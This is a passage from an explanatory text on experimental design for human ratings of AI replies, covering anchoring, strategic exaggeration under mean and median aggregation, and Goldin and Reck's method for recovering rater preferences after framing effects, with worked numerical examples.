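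These items should come last because they teach people to exaggerate. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, the share of honest votes under the mean fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth when participants did not know each other's preferences. Practice rounds with feedback would also teach exaggeration, so they are useful for finding out what experienced raters might do but distort a measurement of what raters do now.

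The sentence about how the scores will be used can also act as a frame. If it makes raters stricter, it raises the scores after both numbers and cancels out of the estimate. But a rater who hears that a score counts may also think harder and rely less on the number. Anchoring might then shift scores by 12 points in the unused group and by 6 in the mean group, a difference of −6 without any exaggeration. Comparing the mean with the median avoids most of this problem, since scores count under both. The direction of the effect also helps, because extra care can reduce the number's effect to zero but can't push scores away from the number.

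One score barely changes the mean of a large pool, so a result from groups of five may not apply to a dataset with thousands of raters. The researcher could randomly vary the group size and ask raters how much they think one score can change the mean.

Raters may also be more likely to quit under the median if they realise that usually only one or two people can change it, whereas every score affects a mean. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) compared participation under the two rules in a field experiment. In the rating experiment, the researcher should report how many raters drop out under each rule, since unequal dropout could create a difference between the groups.

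Finally, the number may be real evidence about the reply. To prevent this, the researcher can tell raters that a coin toss chose between a low and a high set of earlier scores. The four scores still count towards the result, so raters still have an incentive to offset them. The assigned-value items provide a check, because other people's scores contain no information about a value the researcher has assigned. If scores on these items still move towards the number when the result is the median, the reason can't be that raters learned something about the reply, although a rater who failed the quiz might just be confused.

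### Recovering preferences after a framing effect

If the experiment finds anchoring and no exaggeration, the scores that raters gave with no number on the screen are the best guide to their views. Often a developer has no such scores, only answers from people who each saw one of two frames. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show what can still be learned from choices between two options. They make four assumptions:

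- The frame does not change what people prefer.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose under either frame, as when a researcher assigns frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Goldin and Reck's 2018 working paper of the same title gives the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40% give permission, and if they have to opt out, 65% do. Raters judging whether a reply is harmful could produce the same figures, with 40% saying yes after seeing the number 30 and 65% after seeing the number 70.

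Under the four assumptions, anyone who says yes after seeing 30 would also have said yes after seeing 70. So 40% of raters would say yes under both frames. By the same reasoning, the 35% who say no after seeing 70 would say no under both, and the remaining 25% follow the number. The share of consistent raters who consider the reply harmful is

Y₃₀ / (Y₃₀ + 1 − Y₇₀) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 53%

where Y₃₀ and Y₇₀ are the shares who say yes after each number. The calculation works even though nobody answered twice and the researcher can't tell which raters are consistent.

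It leaves open what the other 25% think. If none of them consider the reply harmful, 40% of all raters do, and if all of them do, 65% do. To learn more, Goldin and Reck suggest changing something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they prefer. Suppose that with more time, 45% say yes after seeing 30 and 50% after seeing 70. Then 95% are consistent, and 47% of those consider the reply harmful. The extra time made 20% of raters consistent, and only a quarter of them (5/20) consider the reply harmful.

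The working paper also applies the method to a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. The method implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would have made the same choice under either system, and that 77.7% of those wanted the pension. Goldin and Reck estimate that 75% of all employees wanted it, assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay had the same preferences.

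The method depends heavily on the fourth assumption. Without it, we could conclude from the harm example only that between 5% and 100% of all raters consider the reply harmful. Exaggeration violates this assumption, because strategic raters in the mean group move away from the number while anchored raters move towards it. The method is therefore safer with answers from the median or unused group. The first assumption fails if raters learn something from the number.

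Strategic raters who never change their answer are a more serious problem, because they violate the third assumption. Suppose that of the 40 raters in every 100 who always say "harmful", 10 privately consider the reply harmless but want a more cautious model. The true share of consistent raters who consider the reply harmful is then 30/75, or 40%, but the method still gives 53%, a majority. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their approach fails when people make the same mistake under every frame, and a lie repeated under every frame has the same effect on the formula.

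Promising these raters that nobody will use their answers might expose them, though showing more frames would not. If the ten then answer honestly, the share saying yes falls to 30% after seeing 30 and to 55% after seeing 70, and the formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 40%. A gap between this 40% and the 53% in the group whose answers will be used would reveal the misreporting, unless the ten don't believe the promise and keep saying "harmful".
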